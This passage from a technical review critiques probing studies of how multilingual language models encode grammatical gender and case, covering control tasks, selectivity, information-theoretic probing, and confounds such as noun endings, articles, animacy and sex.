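| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

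At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, so its selectivity is negative. The real labels still take far fewer bits to encode, which means they follow a simpler pattern. The online code gave similar results, and the code lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings. This largely solves Hewitt and Liang's practical problem of choosing the right probe size.

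Code length doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech best. The real labels take the fewest bits at layer 1, but selectivity is higher at layer 2. A short code also doesn't show which pattern the probe found. Even if hidden states encoded only spelling, the probe could compress gender labels somewhat, because endings like *-chen* indicate gender. Repeated nouns also shorten the code.

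### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the choice between reading the model and learning the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which a probe can only underestimate:

information in the hidden state ≥ uncertainty about the label − uncertainty left after the probe's prediction

The best probe is then the one that predicts best, however large it is. Following Hewitt and Liang's advice to prefer selective probes would make the estimate worse.

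But the same framework implies that hidden states contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, provided that no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states. This assumption is very plausible for vectors of hundreds of numbers. The model computes hidden states from the sentence, and no computation can add information about the label that the sentence did not contain. Under this assumption, someone could also in principle work back from the hidden states to the sentence, so the hidden states contain no less information than the sentence.

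This argument holds even if the model has learned nothing. A perfect probe would do equally well on a trained mBERT and on one with random weights, and its score would show only how far the sentences determine the label. Real probes are far from perfect, and in the survey of 247 tasks they did much better on the trained mBERT than on the random one. On Pimentel and colleagues' view, this gap must come from how easily a small network with 2,000 examples can extract the information, since both models contain the same information about the label.

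They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when knowing a language involves memorising so many words. This is a fair point about the language model, which has to store the gender of *Gabel* somehow, but it is less convincing for the probe. If the probe learned the gender of *Gabel* from the treebank, its correct answer is no evidence that the model stored it.

Their own experiment compared mBERT with fastText, whose vectors ignore context, on parts of speech in 11 languages. mBERT gave the higher estimate in only five, and its largest gain was 8.8%, in Korean. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, which depend more on context, mBERT gave higher estimates in all 11 languages, but by at most about 12%. High scores on a feature that mostly follows from the word, such as gender, are therefore poor evidence of what a model learned about sentences.

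Pimentel and colleagues concluded that research should focus on ease of extraction, but left others to define it. Voita and Titov's code length is a reasonable candidate, since it is short when a simple probe or a few examples are enough to extract the information. However, it measures ease for a probe, and the same information may be easy or hard for the model's later layers to use, or irrelevant to them. Neither approach shows which is the case.

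### Inflection in 25 newer models

Li and Subramani applied control tasks to 25 more recent models, ranging from BERT Base, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. They tested 19 on English and six on each of Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At each layer, one probe predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past, and another predicted its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form (*walk* for *walked*).

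Linear probes got inflection right 90% to 100% of the time at most depths, except in Turkish, where accuracy was mostly between 80% and 90%. Selectivity was usually between 0.4 and 0.6, or 40 to 60 points. Accuracy on lexemes fell with depth, for example from 86% to 51% in BERT Base on English. Li and Subramani describe the selectivity for lexemes as near zero, although it reaches 0.22 in their Russian results. A low value is expected even if the models retain information about words, because almost every word form belongs to a single lexeme, which makes predicting lexemes close to a word-by-word labelling task.

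The probes again became less selective as they became more powerful. In the middle of BERT Base's layers, using a small neural network as the probe raised accuracy on English inflection from 97.7% to 98.3%, but selectivity fell from 56 to 42 points.

Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the probes' scores on random labels, which are informative in their own right. These are percentages for English inflection with linear probes:

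| | Lowest layer, real | Lowest layer, random | Top layer, real | Top layer, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 93.4 | 58.6 | 95.1 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.2 | 87.1 | 96.2 | 46.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 94.2 | 92.5 | 95.3 | 46.9 |

Selectivity rises steeply from the lowest layer to the top, almost entirely because the probe does worse on the random labels. Its accuracy on the real labels hardly changes. Individual words become harder for the probe to recognise in higher layers, without inflection becoming much easier to read.

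The 92.5% for Pythia also means that most of the test words must have appeared in training, because a probe can't know the random label of a new word. Li and Subramani do not mention keeping training and test words separate, and their English word forms occur almost five times each on average. Memorisation could explain most of the accuracy on inflection at the lowest layers of Llama and Pythia, but it explains much less at higher layers.

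They also probed Pythia at several points in its training, starting after a single step, and concluded that inflection stabilises early because accuracy on it was high from the beginning. But after one step a model's weights are still practically random, so the early accuracy more likely comes from the probe recognising words. Selectivity is the better evidence of learning, and it rose quickly over the first few checkpoints.

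None of the labels concerns gender or case, even in German and Russian, which have both. The English labels are singular, plural, base form, past, third person, positive, comparative and superlative. One probe chooses from the whole list, so its overall accuracy also depends on distinctions other than number, such as telling a singular noun from a past-tense verb. The accuracies for individual labels are more useful. Averaged over layers, linear probes recognised 97% to 99% of English plurals and 88% to 92% of German ones. The German figures may be lower because some nouns, like *Löffel*, have the same form in the singular and plural. The study is decent evidence that number is linearly decodable from newer models. It makes linear decoding of gender and case more plausible, but doesn't test either.

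Li and Subramani also tried to change inflection inside the models. For each pair of categories, such as singular and plural, they took the difference between the average hidden states and added it to the hidden state of a word. In most models, this changed the label predicted by a linear probe in 98% to 100% of cases, but shifting a hidden state this way almost inevitably changes a linear probe's prediction.

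The invented nouns from the previous section show why. The two masculine training nouns average (3, 2) and the two feminine ones (2, 3.5). Subtracting the masculine average from the feminine one gives (−1, 1.5), and adding this to *Löffel*, at (4, 3), gives (3, 4.5). The probe's score, h₂ − h₁, rises from −1 to 1.5, so the probe now classifies *Löffel* as feminine. This calculation doesn't use a language model. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured the classifier's response and not the model's output, so their experiment can't establish that a model would then write a different word form.

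### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent. Linear probes miss any arrangement that a flat boundary can't separate, like the four nouns at the corners of a square in the previous section. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes more generally that failure may only mean a linear probe can't recover the structure well.

Larger probes can also fail. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that mBERT held 4.2% less information than fastText about Turkish parts of speech. By their own argument this is impossible, because mBERT's hidden states identify the word and fastText's vectors contain no information beyond the word's identity. They attributed the result to the difficulty of training a probe on limited data.

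A probe's score also depends on the choice of examples. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied social bias, but the same problem arises with grammar. They describe a probe that separates two genders perfectly when every sentence contains a word like *he* or *she*. With the same model but a realistic sample, where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute, it scores 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. With only a hundred sentences and fewer such words, it scores 0.55, which could easily be chance. Hai and Li recommend calculating in advance how many examples a probe would need to detect an effect of a given size, and calling a null result "underpowered" if the sample was smaller.

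The low scores for Irish noun gender in the survey of 247 tasks have several possible explanations. mBERT may have learned little about Irish gender, or it may encode gender in a form the probe could not detect or in a subword the probe did not receive. The 2,000 examples may also have been too few. A low score would be stronger evidence that the model had learned little if the same probe, with the same amount of data, could detect a comparable feature, and if neither more examples nor a larger probe raised the score.

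## Separating grammatical gender from spelling, meaning and sex

A probe that labels new nouns correctly may be detecting something other than gender that nouns of the same gender share. Feminine nouns in Spanish mostly end in *-a*, often follow *la*, and mostly refer to women if they refer to people. A probe can do well by detecting any one of these signals. Researchers can rule out a signal by testing the probe on nouns or sentences where that signal doesn't predict gender.

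| Signal | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Noun ending | Spanish nouns in *-o* are mostly masculine, those in *-a* mostly feminine | Endings the probe never saw in training, or exceptions such as *la mano* ("the hand") |
| Article or adjective nearby | French *la table verte* | Words with one form for both genders, such as *l'* and *rouge* ("red") |
| Animacy | Most Swedish nouns for people are common gender, not neuter | Inanimate nouns only |
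| Sex of the person | French *danseuse*, a female dancer | Inanimate nouns, or nouns whose gender never changes, such as Spanish *la víctima* ("the victim") |
| Stereotype | *Nurse* suggests a woman | Inanimate nouns, or nouns whose gender goes against the stereotype |
| Meaning of the noun | German names for fruit are mostly feminine | Test nouns from topics missing from the training set |

In French, *l'arbre* ("the tree") is masculine and *l'école* ("the school") is feminine, but both take the article *l'*, which doesn't show gender. A bidirectional model can still get the gender from a later adjective, such as the feminine *grande*. *Rouge* ("red") has the same form in both genders, so if a probe labels both nouns correctly in *l'arbre est rouge* and *l'école est rouge*, the model must have learned something about the nouns themselves.

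An apparent gender signal could still come from the noun's ending, so a strict test combines several controls. For example, it could compare the Spanish sentences *mi puente es grande* ("my bridge is big") and *mi torre es grande* ("my tower is big"). *Puente* is masculine and *torre* is feminine, but both end in *-e* and name inanimate things, and neither *mi* nor *grande* changes with gender.

An article is a confound only when it appears in the sentence the probe is tested on. If a model read *la torre* many times in training and now encodes *torre* as feminine even without an article, it has learned the noun's gender from the best available evidence. But it may have stored only a link between *torre* and *la*, not an abstract gender category.

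### How much endings and neighbouring words explain

fastText vectors combine a word's spelling with information about its typical neighbours, because training adjusts them to predict the words that usually appear nearby. In the survey by Acs and colleagues, that was enough to come within 6.3 points of mBERT on the gender of nouns (80.9% against 87.2%).

The last 6.3 points don't necessarily reflect deeper knowledge of gender either, because mBERT's hidden state for a noun, unlike a fastText vector, can contain information about the article in the test sentence.

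Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, tried to measure how much of the gender information in noun vectors comes from articles. Swedish has two genders, common and neuter, with the articles *en* and *ett*. They trained fastText on Swedish Wikipedia, then trained a classifier to predict gender from the noun vectors. It was right 91.4% of the time. When they deleted all articles from the text before training fastText, accuracy fell to 85.6%. When they instead reduced words to their stems, it fell to 84.7%. Always choosing the more frequent gender would score about 70%.

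About three quarters of the lead over guessing remained without the articles, although they call the drop dramatic. Some of that remaining lead may come from adjectives, since Swedish *stor* ("big") becomes *stort* with a neuter noun. The noun's spelling and meaning may also contribute. Another of their results suggests that spelling does. In a Swedish version of ELMo, gender was slightly easier to read from the layer that represents each word without its context (93.8%) than from the top layer (91.2%).

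### Same-gender nouns in static word vectors

Before transformers became standard, researchers studied the same problem in static word vectors like those of fastText. In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) compared 529 pairs of inanimate nouns in Italian and German. They measured how similar the two vectors in each pair were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. They used English translations of the pairs as a control.

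| | Italian | Same pairs in English | German | Same pairs in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns of the same gender | 0.442 | 0.424 | 0.491 | 0.446 |
| Nouns of different gender | 0.385 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.403 |
| Gap | 0.057 | 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.043 |

In both German and Italian, nouns of the same gender are closer together than nouns of different genders. In German, more than half of this gap also appears in English, where gender can't be the cause, so the German nouns that share a gender in this sample must also be somewhat closer in meaning. Gender has the larger effect in Italian, though without the English columns it would have seemed larger in German.

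Gonen and colleagues attribute the effect to agreement. The Italian words *viaggio* ("journey", masculine) and *gita* ("trip", feminine) mean nearly the same, but *viaggio* appears with *lungo* ("long") and *gita* with *lunga*. The training program treats *lungo* and *lunga* as unrelated words, so the two nouns seem less similar than they are.

To test this, they removed gender from the neighbouring words and trained new vectors. In Italian they changed all neighbouring words to their feminine forms, and in German they replaced them with dictionary forms. This removed 92% of the amount by which the Italian gap exceeded the English one, and all of the excess in German. Even small traces of gender left in the neighbouring words mattered a lot. An earlier attempt in Italian changed all neighbouring words to masculine forms and removed only 35% of the excess, partly because it could turn the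 common feminine *delle* ("of the", "some") into *degli*, a rarer masculine form. *Degli* then marked feminine nouns almost as well as *delle* had.

They also tried a shortcut that works on finished vectors. It finds a "gender direction" from pairs such as *he* and *she*, then subtracts from each noun's vector the part that lies along that direction. Afterwards the nouns measured exactly zero on the gender direction, but the distances between them hardly changed, and the Italian gap only shrank from 0.057 to 0.049.

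### Looking for a gender direction in transformers

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, looked for a similar direction in transformers, but estimated it from inanimate nouns. They collected 5,988 nouns in Spanish and 5,998 in French, half masculine and half feminine. They placed each noun in ten fixed, neutral templates and also collected Wikipedia sentences containing it. They then took hidden states from the last layer of four bidirectional models: mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa for both languages, BETO for Spanish and CamemBERT for French.

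They estimated the direction in three ways. The simplest was to subtract one gender's average hidden state from the other's. The second was to train a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between the two genders, and take the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The third was linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction along which the genders are furthest apart relative to the spread within each.

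They consider a direction good if removing it closes the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns but preserves the gap between 100 pairs of job titles, such as *actor* and *actriz*, where the difference has a meaning. The noun score is the share of the first gap that disappears, and the occupation score is the share of the second gap that remains. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

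| Direction | Noun score | Occupation score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li conclude that the difference of averages captures grammatical gender best. The noun score is a weak basis for that conclusion, and the paper defines the score in two incompatible ways.

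According to the first definition, they remove the gender direction d from a noun's hidden state e and then measure what is left along the same direction. With d scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

e′ = e − (e · d) d

and its position along d is

e′ · d = e · d − (e · d)(d · d) = 0.

This is zero for every noun and any direction, even a random one, so the noun score would always be 1. The occupation score, which the paper first describes in the same way, would always be 0. The published scores differ from these values, so Xiao and Li must have computed something else.

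The second definition measures the gap along a "raw semantic gender direction", presumably the one they derive elsewhere in the paper from lists of male and female words. The score can then vary, but it still favours the difference of averages if the gap is the distance between the average masculine and the average feminine noun. For the invented German nouns from the earlier sections, the averages were (3, 2) for masculine and (2, 3.5) for feminine. Removing the direction of the difference leaves the masculine average at (3, 2) and moves the feminine average to the same point, so there is no gap between them along any direction.

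Xiao and Li scored nouns that they had not used to estimate the direction, so the nouns' averages would not coincide exactly, but with thousands of nouns they would come very close. The noun score of 0.930 is therefore mostly a consequence of the arithmetic. The same arithmetic would explain why the noun score fell clearly for BETO, CamemBERT and mBERT when Xiao and Li gave less weight to nouns with strong male or female associations. The score compares plain averages, so removing a weighted average leaves a gap.

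The paper also concludes that templates give better directions than Wikipedia sentences. The noun score was higher with templates in all six combinations of language and model, but by no more than 0.016. Without weighting, the combined score was higher with Wikipedia sentences in three of the six.

Fixed templates remove differences in topic, but they also make the articles a more regular signal of gender. Xiao and Li adjusted the articles and other agreeing words to fit each noun, so masculine nouns appear near masculine forms and feminine nouns near feminine ones. Spanish noun endings also differ between the two groups. The direction could therefore represent the difference between *la* and *el*, the difference between *-a* and *-o*, gender itself, or a mixture. Templates with *mi* or *l'*, which do not show gender, and nouns with uninformative endings would help distinguish these possibilities.

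### Sex and stereotypes

In nouns for people, grammatical gender is also tied to sex. *GeNRe* (2025) explains that French nouns of this kind usually take the gender of the person they refer to. The masculine is also the default for people in general and for mixed groups. A probe trained on *acteur* and *actrice* could therefore learn to detect whether a noun refers to a man or a woman, without learning anything that applies to nouns for objects, such as *table*.

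Some nouns keep their gender whoever they refer to. Spanish *persona* and *víctima* are always feminine, and *individuo* ("individual") is always masculine. Such words made up 5.8% of the words for people in the Spanish texts studied in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024). Though rare, they are useful for testing whether a probe detects grammatical gender or sex. If a sentence makes clear that *la víctima* is a man, a probe for grammatical gender should predict "feminine" and a probe for sex should predict "male". The test would have to hide the article, because the grammatical gender probe could otherwise get the right answer from *la*.

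Stereotypes are harder to separate from sex, even in English. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared predictions based on a word's meaning, such as *she* after *woman*, with those based on a stereotype, such as *she* after *nurse*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces at least 80% of each behaviour. In Llama, the connections behind a stereotyped prediction ("The nurse identifies as female") were enough to fully reproduce a factual one ("She identifies as female"). Switching off the neurons most important for stereotypes also sharply reduced correct predictions about words like *woman*.

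This means that a probe or intervention developed on job titles may involve both sex and stereotype, and grammatical gender adds a third thing to separate in languages that have it. English has no grammatical gender, so this is not evidence about it.

*Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) used words whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as French *une sentinelle* ("a guard"), which is feminine although most people imagine a man. The researchers gave 200 such words in five languages to three image generators and compared the pictures with those for the English translations. Masculine words produced men in 73% of the pictures, compared with 22% for their English translations. Feminine words produced women in 38%, compared with 28%.

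Grammatical form clearly affected the pictures, but the nouns may not be the reason. The French prompts also contained feminine or masculine forms of other words, such as *engagée* or *engagé* ("engaged"). These forms usually indicate a person's sex, so an image generator could respond to them without having any information about the gender of *sentinelle*.

### Does gender colour what models associate with objects?

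Objects have no sex, but the grammatical gender of their nouns might still affect how people think of them. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (Kann, 2019) describes the best-known evidence, an experiment from the early 2000s by the psychologist Lera Boroditsky and colleagues. German and Spanish speakers gave English adjectives for 24 objects whose nouns have opposite genders in the two languages. For a key, whose noun is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish, the German speakers offered words like *hard* and *jagged*, while the Spanish speakers offered words like *elegant* and *fragile*. Boroditsky and colleagues never published the experiment in full, and two later attempts to replicate it failed.

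If the effect were real, language models could pick it up from text, and a probe that seemed to detect feminine nouns might instead be detecting "elegant things". Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, ran a version of the experiment on Mistral 7B in ten languages. They asked the model 50 times for adjectives describing each noun and translated the answers into English, which removed any gendered endings. A small network then predicted the noun's gender from the adjectives, with accuracy ranging from 54.3% in Hindi to 69.0% in Greek.

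Mihaylov and Shtedritski describe this as reliably better than chance, but the genders were not equally common in their noun lists. In Italian, 76% of the nouns are masculine, so always answering "masculine" would beat the network's 68.2%. Always choosing the more common gender would also beat the network in French, Czech and Portuguese. A fairer measure averages the network's accuracy on masculine and on feminine nouns, so guessing scores 50%. By that measure the network beat guessing in every language, with 54% in Hindi and 70% in Greek. The Hindi result could easily be luck, because the test set had only about 83 nouns. Leaving out nouns for people made little difference on average, although accuracy in Spanish fell from 63.3% to 55.3%.

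The adjectives therefore contain some information about gender. It is harder to tell whether gender influences the adjectives or meaning influences both. If small, delicate objects happened to have feminine nouns more often than other objects did, the adjectives used with them would predict gender even if no person or model associated femininity with delicacy.

Mihaylov and Shtedritski's most surprising result has the same weakness. A network trained on nine languages predicted gender in the tenth with an average accuracy of 57.9%, which they interpret as a bias that the languages share. But they chose nouns from overlapping lists of common meanings, and nouns with the same meaning often have the same gender in related languages. The word for "moon" is feminine in Spanish, Italian, French and Portuguese. A network that has learned which adjectives describe the moon in three of these languages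 can predict the noun's gender in the fourth, even if the language model has no bias.

Kann tested the claim on ordinary text in nine languages. She reduced the words around each noun to their dictionary forms, so that Spanish *la llave bonita* ("the pretty key") became *el llave bonito*. She then trained static word vectors on the result and tried to predict each noun's gender from them. If speakers choose different words to describe things whose nouns are feminine, the prediction should still succeed. She found evidence against gender having any such influence on word choice.

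To study meaning directly, Stańczak, Du and colleagues collected adjectives used with several hundred inanimate nouns per language in the German, Spanish, Hebrew, Polish and Portuguese Wikipedias (*The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, 2023). They first measured how much information a noun's gender gives about its adjectives, and found between 0.24 and 0.55 bits. This agrees with the correlation they set out to re-examine, which was reported in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020).

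Next they asked which adjectives people would use if the nouns kept their meanings but had a different gender. They trained a network to predict an adjective a from a noun's meaning n and its gender g, and averaged its predictions over the nouns:

p(a | do(g)) = Σₙ p(a | g, n) p(n)

Here "do(g)" means setting the gender to g for every noun, whatever its real gender. If gender itself influences adjectives, these averages should differ between masculine and feminine. The difference was less than 0.001 bits in every language. The result was the same with two kinds of vectors for meaning, one from text without adjectives and one from dictionaries of related words.

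In all five languages, the paper's test found a statistically significant difference from networks trained on shuffled genders, although the abstract calls the remaining effect insignificant. The effect is tiny, and its size matters more here than whether it is exactly zero.

The method is limited because each noun has only one gender, so the network could not be trained on the same noun as both masculine and feminine. More text would not change this. With fewer than a thousand nouns per language, the network could learn most of the adjectives from the noun's meaning vector and make little use of gender, even if gender had some influence. The vectors were also rough. Their agreement with human judgments of similarity ranged from 0.09 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. The study is good evidence that the correlation of up to 0.55 bits greatly overstates any influence of gender, but weaker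 evidence that gender has no influence.

The correlation is a problem for probing whatever its cause. Using only inanimate nouns rules out sex as a cue, but a probe may still predict gender better than chance from the nouns' meanings. Nouns like those in Boroditsky's experiment can be used to test for this. "Spoon" is masculine in German (*Löffel*) and feminine in Spanish (*cuchara*), and "fork" is the reverse (*Gabel* and *tenedor*). A single probe that labels all four correctly in a multilingual model cannot be relying on meaning alone.

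## Separating case from sentence role, word order and article form

Because a noun's case depends on its sentence, a case probe can succeed by detecting anything in the sentence that tends to go with a particular case. This German sentence contains the same noun in two cases:

*Der Hund jagt den Hund des Nachbarn.* ("The dog chases the neighbour's dog.")

The first *Hund* is nominative and the second is accusative, and only the articles *der* and *den* show it. A probe that labels both correctly may have detected the article, the noun's position relative to the verb, or which dog is chasing the other. If the dog were chasing a ball, animacy would help too, because subjects are more often animate than objects.

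Changing the sentence can remove some of these cues. *Den Hund des Nachbarn jagt der Hund* puts the object first, which changes the emphasis but not the meaning. In *Die Katze jagt die Maus* ("The cat chases the mouse"), both nouns are feminine, so the articles don't show which is the subject. But then German speakers also have to rely on word order and on knowing that cats chase mice.

### Articles, endings and postpositions

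In the survey by Acs and colleagues, probes for the case of German nouns scored 72.9% with mBERT and 80.7% with XLM-RoBERTa. Both are more than 10 points below the models' averages for noun case across languages. They attribute this to the articles, which carry nearly all the case marking but often have the same form in different cases. Scores for proper names were even lower, at 66.6% and 68.8%. Many names consist of several words, and the probe might be given any one of them.

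If the twelve singular combinations of gender and case were equally common, a probe that detected only the article could identify the case 67% of the time. *Den*, *dem* and *des* each belong to a single case, which settles five combinations. *Der*, *das* and *die* cover the other seven, and the best guess for each article gets one right, for a total of 8 out of 12. A probe that also detects the noun's gender can tell that *der* before a masculine noun is nominative, which raises the total to 9 out of 12, or 75%. Real text has other proportions, as well as plurals and nouns without articles, but a probe could still score in the seventies while detecting little beyond the article and the gender.

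The probes also did poorly on case in Arabic adjectives, scoring 65.8% with mBERT and 72.2% with XLM-RoBERTa. These adjectives usually follow their noun and agree with it in case, but Acs and colleagues point to exceptions. Elative forms (comparatives and superlatives) do not agree, and an adjective sometimes precedes a genitive noun without being genitive itself. They suggest that the probe had too few examples to learn such exceptions. Another likely reason for the low scores is that Arabic marks most cases with short vowels, which ordinary writing leaves out. But Stanza, a standard program for grammatical labelling, scored 81.6% on the same task, so the sentences evidently contain more information about case than the probes extracted.

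For German, Irish and Arabic nouns, the word before the noun contributes more to the probe's accuracy than the noun itself. For Hindi nouns, the postposition after the noun contributes more. For Hindi adjectives, the most useful word is two places to the right, which is where the postposition would be if the order is adjective, noun, postposition. For Hindi proper names, showing the probe the name itself lowered its accuracy on average. A probing score for case can therefore reflect an ending in Finnish, an article in German and a postposition in Hindi.

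### Two ways of marking subjects and objects

Case also overlaps with role, meaning whether a noun is the subject or the object. The overlap differs between languages, which gives researchers a way to separate the two. Linguists distinguish three roles: the subject of a verb that has an object (A), the object (O), and the subject of a verb without an object (S).

| Role | Example | Nominative-accusative | Ergative-absolutive |
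|---|---|---|---|
| A | ***The lawyer** chased the dog* | nominative | ergative |
| S | ***The lawyer** laughed* | nominative | absolutive |
| O | *The lawyer chased **the dog*** | accusative | absolutive |

English pronouns follow the nominative-accusative system, so the subject is *she* in both *she laughed* and *she chased the dog*, while the object is *her* in *the dog chased her*. In an ergative-absolutive version of English, the subject of an intransitive verb would have the same form as the object of a transitive verb, so people would say *her laughed*.

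Basque is ergative-absolutive, so the subject "the man" is *gizona* in *gizona etorri da* ("the man has come") but *gizonak* in *gizonak mutila ikusi du* ("the man has seen the boy"). Basque has syncretism too. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) notes that the ending *-ak* marks both the ergative singular and the absolutive plural, so *gizonak* can also mean "the men".

Hindi is split-ergative, which means that it uses both nominative-accusative and ergative-absolutive patterns. According to *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), a subject takes the ergative marker *ne* only if the verb has an object and describes a completed action. The boy is the subject of both *larka roti khata hai* ("the boy eats bread") and *larke ne roti khayi* ("the boy ate bread"), but only the second sentence has *ne*.

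### Classifiers that had never seen an intransitive subject

*Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou et al., 2021) used these differences to study what mBERT encodes about subjects. For each of 24 languages, it took 1,012 A nouns and 1,012 O nouns from treebanks, a number set by what the Basque treebank could supply. It excluded pronouns and the subjects of passive sentences. The O nouns include indirect objects, which are dative in German, so the labels mark roles, not cases.

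They trained 312 small networks to tell A from O, covering the embedding layer and each of mBERT's 12 layers. They then tested these classifiers on S nouns, which were not in the training data. Each classifier can only label an S noun as A or O, so the label shows which of the two S resembles more.

Accuracy in telling transitive subjects (A) from objects (O) was highest in layers 7 to 10, where it exceeded 90% for most languages. The classifiers labeled most intransitive subjects (S) as A, but they gave that label to a larger share of real A nouns. The difference was largest in Basque, Hindi and Urdu (Urdu, like Hindi, is split-ergative). Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that mBERT's hidden states reflect how a language groups S with A or O, although no single transitive sentence shows this.

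A simpler explanation for Basque is that the classifier only learned to detect the ergative ending. S nouns have the same endings as O nouns, so such a classifier would also call S nouns O. The results for Finnish and Estonian make this more plausible. Neither language is ergative, but their S nouns also leaned towards O, and Finnish puts some intransitive subjects in the partitive, a case that is common on objects. However, endings can't fully explain the results, because even the classifiers trained on Basque did not treat S entirely like O.

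Testing a classifier on a different language is a better control, because it can't use Basque endings to classify English nouns. At layer 10, accuracy on A and O averaged 82.61% over all pairs of training and test languages, and some pairs exceeded 90%. The classifiers trained on Basque, Hindi and Urdu were significantly more likely than the others to classify S nouns in other languages as O.

This is the study's best evidence that more than endings is involved, but it comes from only three languages, one ergative and two split-ergative. The reported test also covers only S nouns, so these three classifiers may simply label nouns as O more often in general. Word order could explain part of the 82.61%, because A usually comes before O in English, Basque and Hindi.

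### Why some subjects look more like subjects

Papadimitriou and colleagues then examined which nouns the classifiers were most likely to call A. Three properties mattered:

- **Passive voice.** In *The lawyer was chased by a cat*, the lawyer is the subject but doesn't do the chasing. The classifiers were undecided about such nouns, even in layers where they separated A and S from O well.
- **Animacy.** Among nouns with the same role, being animate raised the probability of A by 16%.
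- **Case.** Among nouns with the same role, being nominative or ergative raised it by 15%.

They conclude that subjecthood in mBERT is a matter of degree and depends partly on meaning. This agrees with linguists such as Bernard Comrie, who described the typical subject as both the one who acts and the topic of the sentence. In *He kicked the ball*, *he* is both. In *The lake, which Jack Frost visited, froze*, the lake is the subject but does nothing and is not clearly the topic.

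The experiment leaves open whether mBERT mixes role with meaning or whether the classifier does. Suppose a model stored role and animacy as two separate yes-or-no features, with r = 1 for subjects and −1 for objects, and a = 1 for animate nouns and −1 for inanimate ones. If most subjects in the training data are animate, a classifier will probably give some weight to both, for example

s = 2r + a, p(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

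| | Animate | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Object | 0.27 | 0.05 |

These probabilities are graded and depend on animacy, even though the hypothetical model stores role as all or nothing. The data strongly support the finding that animacy affects the classifiers, but they don't establish that mBERT itself lacks a sharp category of subject.

Animacy can be a very strong cue to sentence role. In the transitive clauses from English film subtitles that Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) labelled for *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, about 93% of subjects were animate, compared with 11% of objects. Calling every animate noun a subject and every inanimate noun an object would be right about 91% of the time, without using any grammar. The cue must be weaker in the data of Papadimitriou and colleagues,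 because they excluded pronouns, which made up 88% of the subtitle subjects. Training the classifiers on equal numbers of animate and inanimate nouns in each role would remove the cue.

In some languages, a noun's meaning determines whether it gets a case marker. Hebrew puts *et* before definite objects but not indefinite ones, so a probe for the Hebrew accusative might be detecting definiteness. To see how easily models learn such rules, Deng and colleagues inserted artificial markers into English text according to 18 different rules and trained a small GPT-2 model on each version. Among rules that depend on a single noun, the models learned to mark unusual nouns, such as animate objects, better than usual ones, such as inanimate objects. In tests that paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, accuracy was 85% for rules that mark unusual nouns and 68% for rules that mark usual ones,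 compared with 50% for guessing.

### Case in newer models

Very little recent work looks for case inside newer models. Li and Subramani's study of 25 models has no case labels. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) changed internal features for tense, gender and number in Llama 3 8B to alter its translations, but they did not do this for case. Drechsel and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have intervened on case, which they did by adjusting model weights to replace one German article with another.

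Other recent studies of case look only at output. Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, chose a language in which the tense of the verb determines the case of both subject and object:

| Meaning | Georgian | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father builds a house | *Mama sakhls ashenebs* | nominative | dative |
| Father built a house | *Mamam sakhli aashena* | ergative | nominative |
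| Father has built a house | *Mamas sakhli aushenebia* | dative | nominative |

In each of 370 tests, a model has to choose between the nominative, dative and ergative forms of a noun, so guessing would score 33%. Five bidirectional models, including mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, chose correctly 88.6% of the time when the answer was nominative, 48.8% when it was dative and 24.4% when it was ergative.

A noun's role in the sentence made little difference to accuracy. The five models averaged 48% on dative objects and 50% on dative subjects, and nominative objects were about as easy as nominative subjects. How common a case is seems to matter more. The ergative occurs 475 times in the Georgian treebank and the nominative 11,438 times, and when the models got a dative wrong, they chose the nominative 83.2% of the time. But they did not simply choose the nominative everywhere, since they picked the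 dative in about half the tests where it was correct and in at most 11% of those where the nominative was correct.

Language models can learn the ergative. The largest model in the study, a left-to-right model with 1.3 billion parameters, got 84% of the ergatives right when Gallagher and Heyer compared the probabilities of whole sentences. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), models trained on artificial languages generally learned to mark A nouns under both the nominative-accusative and the ergative-absolutive system. The low scores on Georgian ergatives probably reflect how rarely the models had seen them.

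### An experiment that separates case from role

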